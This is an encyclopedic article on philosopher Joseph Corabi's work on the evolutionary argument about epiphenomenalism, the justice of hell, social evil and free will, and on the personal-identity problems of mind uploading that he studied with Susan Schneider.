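# Joseph Corabi: Career and Work on Consciousness, Religion, Mind Uploading and Superintelligence

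## Education, academic post and early work on consciousness

Joseph Corabi is a professor of philosophy at Saint Joseph's University in Philadelphia who writes on consciousness, religion and the theory of knowledge. Readers who follow debates about artificial intelligence are more likely to know his later work on minds and machines. He and the philosopher Susan Schneider studied mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer, as a problem of personal identity, or what makes someone the same person over time. They concluded that the person would probably not survive. In two 2017 papers, he suggested that a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, might be unable to act.

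Corabi received his doctorate from Rutgers University in 2007. The university's list of past dissertations gives his title as "Evolutionary arguments and the mind-body problem" and his dissertation chair as Brian McLaughlin. His Saint Joseph's University page lists his areas as philosophy of mind, epistemology and philosophy of religion, and includes twelve papers from 2008 to 2017. Five are on religious questions, three are on the argument he studied in his dissertation, and the rest are on mind uploading, free will and superintelligence. An undated profile on the website of the interview series Closer to Truth gives his position as Professor and Chair of Philosophy.

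### The evolutionary argument

In his dissertation, Corabi asked whether an ordinary fact about pain and behavior, combined with the fact that human beings evolved, could settle anything about how the mind relates to the body. His summary opens with the example of someone who slices a hand with a steak knife, feels a nasty sensation, and pulls the hand away. Nearly everyone supposes that the hand moves because the cut hurts.

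Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the hurt of a cut on the hand, qualia. According to physicalism, everything about the mind is physical, so the hurt is a state of the nervous system and can make the hand pull away, as other such states can. Interactionist dualists hold that qualia are not physical but do affect the brain and behaviour. Epiphenomenalists hold that the brain causes qualia but that qualia have no physical effects. On their view, nerve signals from the cut produce the hurt and, by a separate route, make the hand pull away. If the hurt were absent but the nerves were unchanged, the hand would move in the same way.

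That last position had serious defenders, though it sounds perverse. Klein (2019), in *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, traces its rise to physiologists of the 1870s who wanted to extend the mechanical account of reflexes to voluntary action. The best known of them, the biologist T. H. Huxley, compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam engine, which the engine produces but which has no effect on the engine. The position also has an awkward consequence unrelated to evolution. According to the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who thinks pains have no physical effects must say either that pains do not cause people to believe they are in pain, or that those beliefs have no physical effects either.

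According to the evolutionary argument, the match between pain and harm, and between pleasure and benefit, is evidence against epiphenomenalism. Corabi credits the argument to Herbert Spencer and William James, though the attribution to Spencer is a little odd. Besedin (2016), in *How strong is the evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism?*, notes that Spencer's supposed statement of it dates from 1870, four years before Huxley formulated the thesis it is meant to refute, and Klein counts Spencer among the epiphenomenalists James was attacking. The version that philosophers discuss comes from James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

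There is a cruder version, which Karl Popper defended in the 1970s: if consciousness did nothing it would be useless, and useless things do not evolve. But useless things evolve all the time, as by-products of useful ones. James himself thought the dread of heights was a by-product of this kind. His own argument against epiphenomenalism starts from a narrower fact, which the by-product reply does not obviously explain. Even if feelings came along for free, why did these particular feelings come along with these particular events? The argument runs as follows, in the order in which Robinson (2014), in *James's Evolutionary Argument*, reconstructs it:

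1. What harms an animal mostly feels bad to it, and what benefits it mostly feels good. Burns, wounds and suffocation are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. James allowed for exceptions, such as drunkenness, but thought they concerned experiences that are either not vital or not universal.
2. If feelings had no effects on behaviour, nothing would explain this match. An animal could find burning delightful and breathing agonising and still, so long as its nerves pulled it back from the fire, leave as many offspring as its neighbours.
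3. If feelings do affect behaviour, natural selection explains the match. An animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and, James reckoned, live for four or five minutes.
4. So the hypothesis that pleasures and pains affect behaviour is better than the hypothesis that they do not.

Corabi's main criticisms concern the idea that the conclusion supports both physicalism and interactionist dualism against epiphenomenalism. This idea is tempting because physicalists and interactionist dualists both accept that feelings have effects.

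### The argument as a comparison of likelihoods

Corabi treats the argument as a matter of probability. The likelihood of a theory is the probability that the evidence would turn up if the theory were true, and evidence favours whichever theory gives it the higher probability. For two theories A and B and the match M, the rule is

P(A | M) / P(B | M) = [P(M | A) / P(M | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

In words, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the ratio of the likelihoods times the odds beforehand.

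Some invented numbers make the dispute easier to follow. Suppose feelings could line up with behaviour in ten equally probable ways, only one of which puts pain with avoidance and pleasure with pursuit. Suppose too that evolution produces the match with probability 0.9 if feelings line up that way, and practically never otherwise. An epiphenomenalist has no reason to expect any one of the ten ways over the others, so under epiphenomenalism the probability of the match is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If the probability is the full 0.9 under rival theories, the match is ten times as likely under them. Someone who started undecided between physicalism and epiphenomenalism should now favour physicalism by ten to one, and someone who started at ten to one for epiphenomenalism should now be undecided.

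Interactionist dualism, one of the rivals, should not get the full 0.9 either. On this view, qualia affect the brain according to laws, but the theory does not specify which laws. Pain might have drawn animals towards its source, and pleasure might have driven them off. Under those laws, natural selection would favour creatures that found food painful and wounds pleasant. They would eat and flee exactly as real animals do, but with pain and pleasure swapped. Selection can explain why creatures have feelings that suit the laws, but not why those laws hold. The interactionist therefore also has to spread the probability over ten possibilities, and ends up with 0.09, the same as the epiphenomenalist.

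The same problem arises for physicalism, even though it needs no extra laws to connect pain with the brain. If pain is a certain neural state, there is no further question of what pain might have been attached to. But nobody can work out which neural state it is without empirical research. Before that research is done, for all anyone can tell, the state that drives avoidance might turn out to be pleasure.

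| What one takes for granted | Epiphenomenalism | Interactionist dualism | Physicalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| If feelings have effects, they have the right ones | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Laws could have given feelings other effects | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Pain could also have turned out to be a different neural state | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

(Illustrative probabilities of the match between feeling and benefit or harm.)

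The top row gives James's argument in its usual form. The other two rows correspond roughly to the two conclusions of Corabi's last chapter. He argued there that even if the general strategy has no fatal flaw, it works against every form of dualism, not only epiphenomenalism. He also argued that the same evidence raises problems for physicalism analogous to those it raises for epiphenomenalism. If he is right about both, the match between pain and harm does not change the odds among the three theories.

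### From the dissertation to the 2014 paper

Corabi returned to the argument several times. In 2008 he published "Pleasure's Role in Evolution", a reply to a paper in which William Robinson, a philosopher at Iowa State University, had criticised James. Klein describes the reply as a defence of James and says that Corabi later came to reject the argument. Corabi's view probably changed less than this suggests, since he had already argued against the argument in his dissertation a year earlier. In its second chapter, he answered other people's objections to show that any flaw in the argument lay elsewhere. The reply to Robinson fits that project, since Corabi could reject Robinson's criticism and still think the argument was flawed.

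In a 2011 paper, Corabi argued that the evolutionary argument, in the words of his title, "is not really an evolutionary argument after all". The abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, gives the version of the argument that Corabi considered most persuasive. In this version, an epiphenomenalist should be very surprised that harmful things so regularly hurt, whereas someone who holds a rival theory, which is left unspecified, should have expected it.

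Corabi (2014), in *The Misuse and Failure of the Evolutionary Argument*, objects to leaving epiphenomenalism's rival unspecified. He argues that defenders of the argument have grossly oversimplified it by treating it as a general case for "physicalism or interactionist dualism" against epiphenomenalism. He also makes a new criticism, which he says decisively refutes every argument of this type. It targets an assumption he finds both in James's version and in his own tidied-up one, that "all precise versions of physicalism will posit just this" connection between the physical and the felt, the one that actually holds. Corabi calls the assumption unjustified and almost certainly false. This assumption is why physicalism stayed at 0.9 in the middle row of the table.

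Corabi's dissertation had already raised the objection that physicalism shares epiphenomenalism's trouble. The 2014 paper seems to add a diagnosis of exactly where the argument goes wrong. It also seems much more confident, since it claims a refutation, whereas the dissertation's first conclusion began with an "even if".

The obvious physicalist answer is that true identities are necessary. Water could not have been anything but H2O, and if pain is a certain neural state, it could not have been any other, so the ten possibilities were never real. In *The Evolutionary Argument for Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch reports and endorses Corabi's response that inference to the best explanation concerns what a theory gives us reason to expect, and that a necessity nobody could have foreseen gives no such reason. She compares this to a theory on which every detail of what happens is necessary. In a sense,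 that theory gives every event a probability of one, but nobody would count each event as strong evidence for it, because it predicts nothing in particular.

A physicalist could also specify that pain is identical to whichever neural state causes avoidance, which makes the match probable. But an epiphenomenalist can make it equally probable by specifying that pain is a by-product of whichever neural state causes avoidance. Mørch thinks each move explains rather little, because it assumes the pairing that needed explaining.

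The criticism does not apply to analytic functionalists, who are physicalists who hold that "pain" means, in part, a state with certain causes and effects, including avoidance. If they are right, the match has a probability near one and no experiment was needed to discover it. Mørch sets the view aside because, if it were true, the match should never have puzzled anyone who understood the word. That seems a good reason not to use James's argument to support functionalism, but Corabi's verdict on physicalism still holds only for the kind most physicalists now accept, on which the identity of pain with a brain state is an empirical discovery.

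### Robinson's defence of James

The journal *Disputatio* published Robinson's reply in the same issue. Robinson does not think James's argument forces anyone to give up epiphenomenalism, and he had said so in the 2007 paper that Corabi answered. He nonetheless defends James, objecting that Corabi misdescribes the argument before refuting it.

They dispute the first step, the statement of the evidence. Corabi holds that one should always use the most determinate evidence available. He considers "cuts hurt and people avoid them" too vague, and thinks the evidence should be that a cut of exactly this type leads, through a quale of exactly that type, to avoidance of exactly that type. He then pictures each theory as a long list of versions, each specifying the entire history of the world in full detail, and asks how the evidence bears on the list.

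Robinson thinks this is "profoundly mistaken". James wanted to explain a general fact about how benefit and harm relate to pleasantness and unpleasantness. A statement that pairs a precise cut with a precise sensation leaves out that the cut is harmful and the sensation unpleasant, which are the features natural selection could explain. Selection would not predict the precise sensation either, because once a harmful stimulus hurts enough to make an animal avoid it, there is little further pressure towards an exact degree of hurt. Physicalism by itself predicts no such pairings and, as Robinson remarks, is compatible with arsenic being delicious.

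Corabi's rule has some merit, because a vague description of the evidence can hide the part that counts against one's own theory. That is why people who reason with probabilities are taught not to discard information. But additional detail shifts the odds only when one theory makes it more probable than another does. If, for illustration, the exact sting of a particular cut has one chance in a thousand on each of the three theories, those probabilities cancel when the theories are compared. According to Robinson, Corabi concedes something close to this later in the same paper, when he says that observing a particular pairing of stimulus and quale neither helps nor hurts any of the general theories. Robinson concludes that such pairings were never the relevant evidence. He seems right, since the detail, though harmless, doesn't favor any of the theories and makes James's argument harder to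 see.

It is much less clear that James gains anything by it. Robinson agrees with Corabi that selection cannot explain why pain leads to avoidance if the laws could have been different. He also agrees that we could intelligibly have found that pleasantness is not identical with a given neural property, and that this is a problem for anyone who uses the argument to support physicalism. He reaches both conclusions while describing the evidence in James's general terms. Mørch also describes it generally, as broad correlations between pain and harm and between pleasure and benefit, and she too finds that ordinary physicalism and ordinary interactionist dualism do no better than epiphenomenalism. So Corabi's negative result does not depend on his contested view of the evidence.

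For Robinson, James's argument survives only as a demand that epiphenomenalists either offer their own explanation of the match or cast doubt on everyone else's. Gertler tries to offer one in *Acquaintance, Parsimony, and Epiphenomenalism*. She suggests that a subject's direct acquaintance with pleasures and pains might explain why the subject forms good or bad associations with a stimulus, even though the pleasures and pains cause nothing physical. The associations do affect behaviour, and so can contribute to survival. The difficulty with such a proposal is that the feelings have to explain the associations without causing them.

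Corabi kept his approach after the exchange. In *Purified by supervenience* (2015), he again used James's argument as the test case for how to handle evidence about the mind, this time combining Bayesian reasoning with supervenience. One kind of thing supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first (feelings, say) without a difference in the second (the brain).

Klein's later reading of James falls between Corabi and Robinson on how detailed the evidence should be. He wants detail about harm and how bad it feels. For practically everyone in any culture, passing a gallstone hurts more than having chapped lips, and breaking a limb hurts more than pulling out a hair. Thirst brings an urge to drink, and salt depletion brings a craving for salt. Biologists take such complexity and precision as signs that selection has shaped a trait, and Klein argues that selection could not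 have shaped feelings that made no difference to survival. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the match between feeling and harm as a by-product. It does not obviously help with Corabi's problem, because a world in which worse injuries brought greater pleasure, and pleasure made animals avoid its cause, would show the same complexity and precision.

Mørch believes there is a reason to rule that world out, because pain could not have had the opposite effect. On what she calls the phenomenal powers view, pain makes a creature try to avoid it because of how it feels, not because a separate law connects the two. She imagines Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and knows almost nothing about it, being cured and then stepping on a nail. According to Mørch, Maya could tell from that single experience that the feeling will make anyone who has it try to escape it, unless they have some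 other motive. If this is right, nine of the ten possibilities in the illustration are ruled out, and the match becomes probable again without anyone having to pick a convenient law.

Much depends on whether the feel of pain and the urge to escape are as tightly connected as Maya's case suggests. Patients with pain asymbolia say that they feel pain but do not mind it, which looks like a direct counterexample. Mørch, following the philosopher Nikola Grahek, answers that ordinary pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, both felt, and that these patients have only the sensory part. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on the unpleasant part being a feeling in its own right and not just the urge to escape under another name. Defending James's argument this way would also be awkward for many of the people who have relied on it, because Mørch suspects that the phenomenal powers view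 is not fully compatible with physicalism.

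## Work on hell, evil, divine foreknowledge and free will

In several of his papers on religion, Corabi asks whether claims that many believers accept can all be true together. In one paper, he discusses an argument that the usual picture of heaven and hell would make God unjust, and also makes a proposal of his own.

### Sider's argument about hell

Sider (2002), in *Hell and Vagueness*, attacks what he calls a binary conception of the afterlife, which combines four claims:

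- Everyone ends up definitely in heaven or definitely in hell. (People in purgatory count as bound for heaven.)
- Everyone in heaven is much better off than everyone in hell.
- Some people go to each.
- God controls the criterion that decides who goes where.

Sider adds the principle that justice rules out treating very similar people very differently. For example, it would be unjust to pay Sally far more than Jimmy if she works only slightly better. Colleges do reject applicants who barely differ from the ones they admit, but their excuse is that they have limited places and incomplete information, and God has neither limitation.

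Suppose, absurdly, that God judges people by how many obscenities they utter, and that every total from zero up to the highest belongs to someone. Then for some number N, a person who uttered N obscenities is in hell and a person who uttered one fewer is in heaven. Sider calls such a cutoff "monstrous". The result is the same if God counts meals given to the hungry or some weighted mixture of good works.

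A Christian may answer that salvation depends on faith, which one either has or lacks. Sider replies that faith has borderline cases, such as the drunkard who repents every Sunday and backslides every Monday, or the person who professes faith at the age of ten, or nine, or eight, and then lives without it. He imagines a long line of people whose states of mind change by tiny steps from faithful to faithless. Two neighbours in the line, Gallant and Goofus, have almost the same state of mind, yet Gallant goes to heaven and Goofus to hell. Admitting all the borderline cases to heaven would not solve the problem, because there is no sharp line between them and the definitely faithless either.

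Philosophers called epistemicists think vague words have sharp limits that people cannot discover. God would presumably know the exact limit of "faithful". Sider doubts that this would help, because even if one particular hair makes the difference between bald and not bald, a man has no more reason to mourn that hair than the one he lost the day before.

He takes more seriously the reply that God owes nobody heaven and so wrongs nobody by being generous to Gallant alone. In the parable of the vineyard, the landowner pays the latecomers a full day's wage and tells the others they have no complaint. But the landowner has limited funds and is handing out a bonus, whereas God would be rescuing one person from agony and leaving a near twin there, even though heaven has room for both.

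### Hidden gaps and mortal sins

In *Hell, Vagueness, and Justice*, Dougherty and Poston (2008) accept Sider's principle about justice but deny that anyone like Goofus and Gallant exists. In their comic parable, the angels advise God to create only a world in which nobody falls close to the cutoff, and to hide the gaps so that people cannot lord it over one another or hurry the damned to their fate.

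Sider had called the existence of such gaps "manifestly false", because every morally relevant quality we meet seems to vary smoothly. Dougherty and Poston reply that we could not expect to see the gaps even if they existed. They imagine two men, Brutal Bart and Reluctant Ralph, who each shoot the boss who fired them and take the petty cash. Bart has no doubts. Ralph barely believes he has a right to the money, wishes he did not want to do it, and deeply regrets it. The two crimes would look the same to an onlooker. The example gives us good reason to distrust our view of other people's characters, but no reason to expect gaps. Confidence and regret also come in degrees, so there could be any number of people between Bart and Ralph.

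One of Corabi's two objections in *Eschatological Cutoffs* (2011) concerns how God could arrange the gaps. Participants in this debate usually assume libertarian free will, on which nothing that happened beforehand settles what a person freely chooses, so God cannot simply make people keep clear of the cutoff. He would need middle knowledge, which means knowing, before he creates anything, what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. Molinism, the view that God has and uses such knowledge, is controversial even among Christians. God would also need some luck, since on this view he does not control what people would freely do, and there might be no suitable world available. And he would seem to be placing certain people in circumstances that he knows will lead them to hell. Corabi considers this a liability but perhaps not a crushing one.

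His other objection is that the gaps would be too small. Suppose one person culpably holds a false and dangerous belief with confidence 0.8 and another with confidence 0.6. The first is somewhat worse. But in standard forms of Christianity heaven is infinitely better than hell, and if justice forbids very different treatment of nearly identical people, it presumably also forbids infinitely different treatment of people who differ only somewhat. This seems the stronger objection, because a believer can simply accept Molinism, but removing people from the middle of the scale will not make the difference between those who remain infinite. However, it has little to do with vagueness and is closer to the old complaint that no finite life could deserve an infinite punishment.

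Corabi's own answer to Sider uses the Catholic idea of mortal sin, a wilful turning away from God that leads to hell if the sinner dies unforgiven. Suppose Manny dies with no unforgiven mortal sins, Moe with one and Jack with 127. If God admits only Manny to heaven, he seems to separate the two most similar people, since Manny and Moe differ by one sin while Moe and Jack differ by 126. Corabi suggests comparing them by ratio instead. Jack's record is then worse than Moe's by a finite factor, but Moe's differs from Manny's in kind. Corabi grants that one is not literally infinitely many times zero, and that he cannot prove that ratios are the right measure.

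But the difference between committing no sins of a certain kind and committing one matters only if that kind of sin is serious enough. Sending someone to hell for a single obscenity would be monstrous even if the next person had uttered none. Mortal sins could be defined by the gravity of the harm, but gravity comes in degrees, so Sider's problem would return. Corabi therefore tries to define mortal sin by motive alone. Perhaps a sin is mortal only if the sinner acts purely from desire, with no respect for any moral belief. He then raises the case of a professional killer who would have committed no mortal sin on this definition, because he always shoots his victims between the eyes out of a belief that needless suffering is wrong.

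Repentance can also be borderline, and Corabi suggests that God might ask a wavering sinner to decide at the moment of death. That could work because the sinner can still make up their mind. But nobody can go back and settle whether an old crime involved a flicker of conscience, and two people who differ only by such a flicker look very much like Goofus and Gallant. Corabi does not present the proposal as a decisive refutation of Sider.

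### Hell as a matter of character

A believer might also stop treating hell as a punishment. On a view popular among philosophical theologians, people are in hell because their characters have become fixed in vice. Almeida's *On Vague Eschatology* (2008) answers Sider along these lines. According to Corabi, Almeida thinks God does no wrong if he sends to hell only people who are beyond any doubt irredeemably evil, and eventually brings everyone else to heaven. Corabi suspects that Almeida and Sider are talking past each other, since Sider asks what people deserve and Almeida asks whether they can still be saved.

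He criticises the view more generally in *Hell and character* (2010). He argues that people who hold it will be forced toward unreasonable claims if they also think that hell has some occupants and accept several independently plausible assumptions. He applies the criticism to Almeida too, because irredeemable evil is a settled state of character. Hartman, a philosopher at Ohio Northern University, also criticises the view, arguing that God could and would change the characters of the damned enough to give them new reasons to repent, and that fixed vice therefore does not explain why hell should be final.

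Sider himself advised giving up either divine judgment or the idea that there are only two outcomes. Joaquin (2019), in *Hell, Heaven, Neither, or Both*, considers three ways of denying a binary afterlife but concludes that a revised version of the puzzle might still defeat them.

### Social evil

Philosophers who ask whether suffering is evidence against God usually divide it into moral evil, which comes from human choices, and natural evil, such as disease and earthquakes. Believers standardly reply that God allows moral evil because free will is valuable, and natural evil because people need a world with regular laws. Poston argues in *Social Evil* that neither defence covers what he calls social evil. This is pain or suffering that results from game-theoretic interactions among many individuals, where the outcome depends on how their choices combine.

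His main example is a drought in Los Angeles. In the smallest version, two households each choose whether to water their garden or save water. The numbers rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with your household's number first.

| | Neighbour waters | Neighbour saves |
|---|---|---|
| **You water** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **You save** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

You do better by watering whether your neighbour waters (2 instead of 1) or saves (4 instead of 3). Your neighbour reasons the same way, so you both water and get 2, although you could both have had 3 by saving.

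In the city-wide version, Poston supposes that the residents are not selfish. Each wants to preserve a beautiful garden and knows that one household cannot affect whether the city runs dry. So each does something that benefits someone and harms nobody, which economists call a Pareto improvement, but together they cause a disaster. As Poston puts it, "the road to hell is paved with Pareto improvements". If nobody has misused free will, the value of free will does not explain the suffering. Regular laws do not explain it either, since the suffering resulted from people's choices.

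In a 2017 chapter, "The Evidential Weight of Social Evil", Corabi argues that such cases are much rarer than they first appear, at least within a Christian ethical framework, according to the abstract on PhilPeople. Poston's table suggests one reason why the framework might matter. If its numbers are amounts that can be added, the two players' scores total 4 if both water, 5 if one does and 6 if neither does. Someone who loves her neighbour as herself will want the higher total, and saving water raises it whatever the neighbour does. If she waters anyway, she has failed to love her neighbour as herself, and the result is ordinary moral evil.

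Poston accepts this for two people but not for larger groups, even groups of saints. He imagines ten saints who run orphanages and raise money from the same donors by letter. If one of them also makes a phone call, a child at her orphanage gets a toy fire truck. If all ten do, the donors grow weary and give less. Poston says that one extra call doesn't affect the other orphanages' donations, which is hard to believe with only ten callers. Suppose a call brings in $300 for the caller's orphanage and costs each of the other nine $50. When all ten call, every orphanage ends up $150 worse off. But a saint who cares equally about all the children will not call, because she will see that her call gains her orphanage $300 and loses the others $450 in total.

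Poston's case is stronger when the group is enormous, because one household's effect on a city's water is invisible. But if a million households together cause a billion dollars of damage, they cause an average of $1,000 each, so it is odd to say that none of them causes any. Poston insists that one household does not even change the probability of a shortage, just as removing one grain from a beach does not affect whether there is enough sand for a castle. But removing enough grains would leave too little sand. A 2013 post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions describes a similar first reaction, that anyone who understands the situation has a duty not to use the water, so social evil is just moral evil, though its author thought Poston might have an answer. Poston's answer is that an act can be permissible even if it would be disastrous for everyone to do it, such as becoming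 a surgeon. That is true, but a household that waters its lawn in a drought is adding to a shortage, while a new surgeon is not usually adding to a glut.

Corabi's conclusion seems plausible for the blameless cases, and perhaps not only for Christians. It would be less comforting in the other cases Poston describes, where people do act wrongly but the suffering is far out of proportion to the wrongs. In his example, Croatian leaders moving for independence in 1990 feared a revolt by the Serbs in their police and military, who could not prove their loyalty because any promise would look like a trick. The leaders dismissed the Serbs, which helped cause the revolt they feared and then a war. If all of this counts as moral evil, social evil is indeed rarer, but a believer would still have to explain why God allows modest wrongs to grow into wars.

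### Design, prophecy and moral responsibility

Corabi had already examined the defence from regular laws in "Intelligent Design and Theodicy" (2009). Supporters of biochemical intelligent design argue that some systems in living cells are evidence of a designer. Many theists also say that God has reason to make a fairly self-sufficient world with simple, stable laws, even though those laws sometimes lead to suffering. Corabi finds at least a strong apparent tension between the two claims. If God would set natural laws aside to build part of a cell, the value of leaving nature alone is a weaker reason for not preventing a cancer. He considers three ways of resolving the tension, in increasing order of plausibility. Theists who can give up either the design argument or this explanation of suffering do not face the problem.

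Middle knowledge, which Corabi thought Dougherty and Poston needed, is also central to his 2013 paper with Rebecca Germino on prophecy. In the Gospels, Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him three times. If Peter is free, hearing this might change what he does. A God with middle knowledge knows what Peter would do if he heard the prophecy, and can decide what to say accordingly. A God with only simple foreknowledge knows what Peter will actually do, but Peter's actual choice comes after Jesus has spoken, so it seems that God can't use this knowledge to decide whether Jesus should speak. The philosopher Alexander Pruss tried to show that people who accept only simple foreknowledge can still account for prophecy, and Corabi and Germino criticise his attempt. Their criticism does not by itself show that Molinism is true, since one could also conclude that God does not prophesy free choices.

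Corabi defends libertarian free will directly in a 2017 paper that Saint Joseph's University lists as "Two Arguments For Impossibilism and Why It Isn't Impossible to Refute Them". Impossibilists think nobody could ever be morally responsible for anything. In the best-known argument for this view, the philosopher Galen Strawson reasons that people act as they do because of the way they are, so to be truly responsible for an action they would have to be responsible for the way they are. They would then have to have chosen to be that way, but that choice would itself have depended on the way they were before, and so on without end. Corabi rejects this argument and a second one that it inspired, and uses their failings to sketch a libertarian account of responsibility. A libertarian can most easily reject the step from actions to character, by saying that a person torn between two courses can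 be responsible for choosing one without having created their own character. The libertarian must then explain why the choice was the person's own doing rather than luck, given that nothing about the person beforehand settled it.

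## Work with Susan Schneider on mind uploading

In 2012 Corabi turned from the religious afterlife to a proposed technological one, mind uploading. In *Metaphysics of Uploading*, Schneider and Corabi (2012) doubted that anyone could survive the process. Schneider, now at Florida Atlantic University, earned her doctorate at Rutgers in 2003 under the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Corabi earned his there four years later, so they may have met as students.

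Corabi and Schneider's article was part of a symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on a long essay by the philosopher David Chalmers, which the journal had published in 2010. The essay was about the singularity, a rapid rise in intelligence in which each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one, and its last part was about uploading. In *The Singularity*, his reply to the 26 contributions, Chalmers counts Corabi and Schneider's among the three that deal mainly with personal identity. The symposium probably explains how Corabi, whose earlier papers were on consciousness and religion, came to write about uploading. The article appeared in 2012, although his university's page dates it to 2014. In *A Critical Enquiry into the Metaphysics for Mind Uploading*, Warby (2021) still named it as one of the few works to address the metaphysics of uploading directly.

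### Chalmers's arguments for and against survival

In *Mind Uploading*, reprinted from part of a longer essay, Chalmers (2014) describes several procedures. In the one that may become feasible first, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the results into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny robots attach themselves to neurons, learn to imitate them and replace them, until no original neurons are left. Both procedures destroy the brain. A scan detailed enough to copy a brain without damaging it would make nondestructive uploading possible, but Chalmers did not see such technology coming soon.

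Chalmers first asks whether an upload would be conscious, since a person would hardly survive as an upload that felt nothing. He supposes that each artificial part does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, so the patient behaves normally throughout and keeps reporting normal experiences. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish when one tiny part changed or fade while the patient went on believing that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that consciousness would probably remain.

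That does not settle whether the upload would be the same person. An exact twin of Chalmers would have experiences just like his, but Chalmers would still die if someone killed him and spared the twin. Philosophers disagree about what else survival requires. Biological theories require the same living brain or organism, while psychological theories require the right continuity of memories and other mental states. Closest-continuer theories hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one. In the case of a teletransporter that builds a duplicate out of new matter, 38% leaned towards calling it survival and 31% towards calling it death.

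Chalmers's argument against survival begins with a procedure that leaves the brain intact. Suppose a scan of Dave produces a conscious upload, DigiDave, and leaves the biological Dave unharmed. It is natural to say that the biological man is Dave, with Dave's friends and possessions, and that DigiDave is a copy. But DigiDave would be just the same if the scan had killed the man, and it is hard to see how that death could turn a copy into Dave. Closest-continuer theorists accept that it could, which makes a person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to treat the case as fission, like that of a person whose two brain hemispheres go on living in separate bodies. Derek Parfit argued that such a person is identical to neither of the resulting people but still has, in both of them, what matters in survival.

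The argument for survival uses gradual replacement. If surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month, it seems absurd to say that he dies in any particular month. But if he never dies, the wholly artificial system after 100 months is Dave. Chalmers then speeds the process up to hours, minutes and seconds, and asks why replacing everything at once should be different in principle. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages preserve Dave's identity, as they do for a ship rebuilt plank by plank. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, and he leans towards thinking they could survive the instantaneous kind, though he would hesitate to try it.

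### The argument from continuity

Corabi and Schneider begin with what kind of thing a person is. On a substratum view, an object is something that underlies its properties and has them, while on a bundle view it is just those properties, suitably tied together. They also distinguish two views of how things last. On the three-dimensional view, all of you is present now, and all of you will be present tomorrow if you survive. On the four-dimensional view, you are spread out in time as well as space, and today's stage of you and tomorrow's are different parts of a longer whole. They initially frame their arguments in these terms but, as Chalmers notes, do not think the central arguments depend on them.

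Their argument against instantaneous destructive uploading goes roughly as follows:

1. If people survive the procedure, they are in a brain at one moment and in a computer, perhaps on another continent, at the next.
2. They do not pass through the places in between.
3. Objects of the kind that people are do not move like that.
4. So people probably do not survive the procedure.

Corabi and Schneider call an uploaded person's move from brain to computer "oddly discontinuous", even if the computer is beside the operating table, because nobody could trace the person's path step by step. Wiley and Koene (2016) quote the passage in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*.

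*How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, a chapter Schneider wrote with another philosopher, Pete Mandik, combines this argument with the problem of copies. It discusses Jake Sullivan, the hero of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who has his brain scanned to escape a tumour and wakes up still in his old body. His brain never moved, and the upload is made of entirely different matter. Technicians could also download it into several androids at once, and at most one of them could plausibly be Jake. Since Jake is still lying on the table, there is little reason to think any of them is. A closest-continuer theorist can account for the surviving original by saying that an upload is Jake only if the man on the table dies. The argument from continuity would still apply, because even then Jake would have had to jump.

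Chalmers rejects the third premise. He imagines that Yale University's early move to New Haven took effect by decree, so that the university was in one town and then in another without passing through the places between them. Databases can move between computers in a similar way. Corabi and Schneider might reply that people are more fundamental than universities, but they meant their arguments to hold even if people are wholly material, in which case people, like universities, are made of smaller things. If people are nonphysical souls, it is unclear why they would have to move continuously.

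The university is a weaker counterexample than it looks. A decree can move a university because what counts as the university depends partly on what people agree on. An oak tree is no more fundamental than a university, but no decree could move it.

The database is closer to what uploaders have in mind, but it raises a different problem. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, points out that a fax machine sends the information on a sheet of paper and leaves the sheet behind. A novel can survive if someone scans it and burns the pages, because it is an abstract thing that many copies share, but a painting cannot. Goldwater concludes that a mind could be uploaded only if it were like the novel, and then every copy would have an equal claim to be the person, whichever came first. Mandik is willing to think of minds this way, but Schneider argues that abstract things such as equations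 have no location, cause nothing and never change, whereas minds change and have effects. She concludes that a mind is at best a particular running of a program, which is a physical thing in a particular place. Anyone who agrees with her needs a better example than a database to show that people can jump.

### Gradual uploading and the 2014 chapter

Corabi and Schneider think gradual uploading faces the same difficulty. In their 2012 article, they place the jump at the "dramatic moment at which the data is assembled by the computer host". Chalmers suspects they have pictured the wrong procedure. In the one he describes, a working mind exists throughout, first 99% biological and 1% silicon, then 98% and 2%, and so on, so nobody has to assemble one from stored data. If the person moves at all, they move one neuron at a time.

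He seems right that no single moment is dramatic. But his own description of gradual uploading allows the new processing to run on a computer that communicates with the skull by radio. Halfway through, half of Dave's mind would be running in his head and half on a machine across town, and no part of it would have travelled between the two. Corabi and Schneider could fairly ask why billions of small jumps should be better than one big one. Ordinary life involves something similar, though. New molecules constantly take over from old ones in slightly different positions, and nobody thinks that this kills us.

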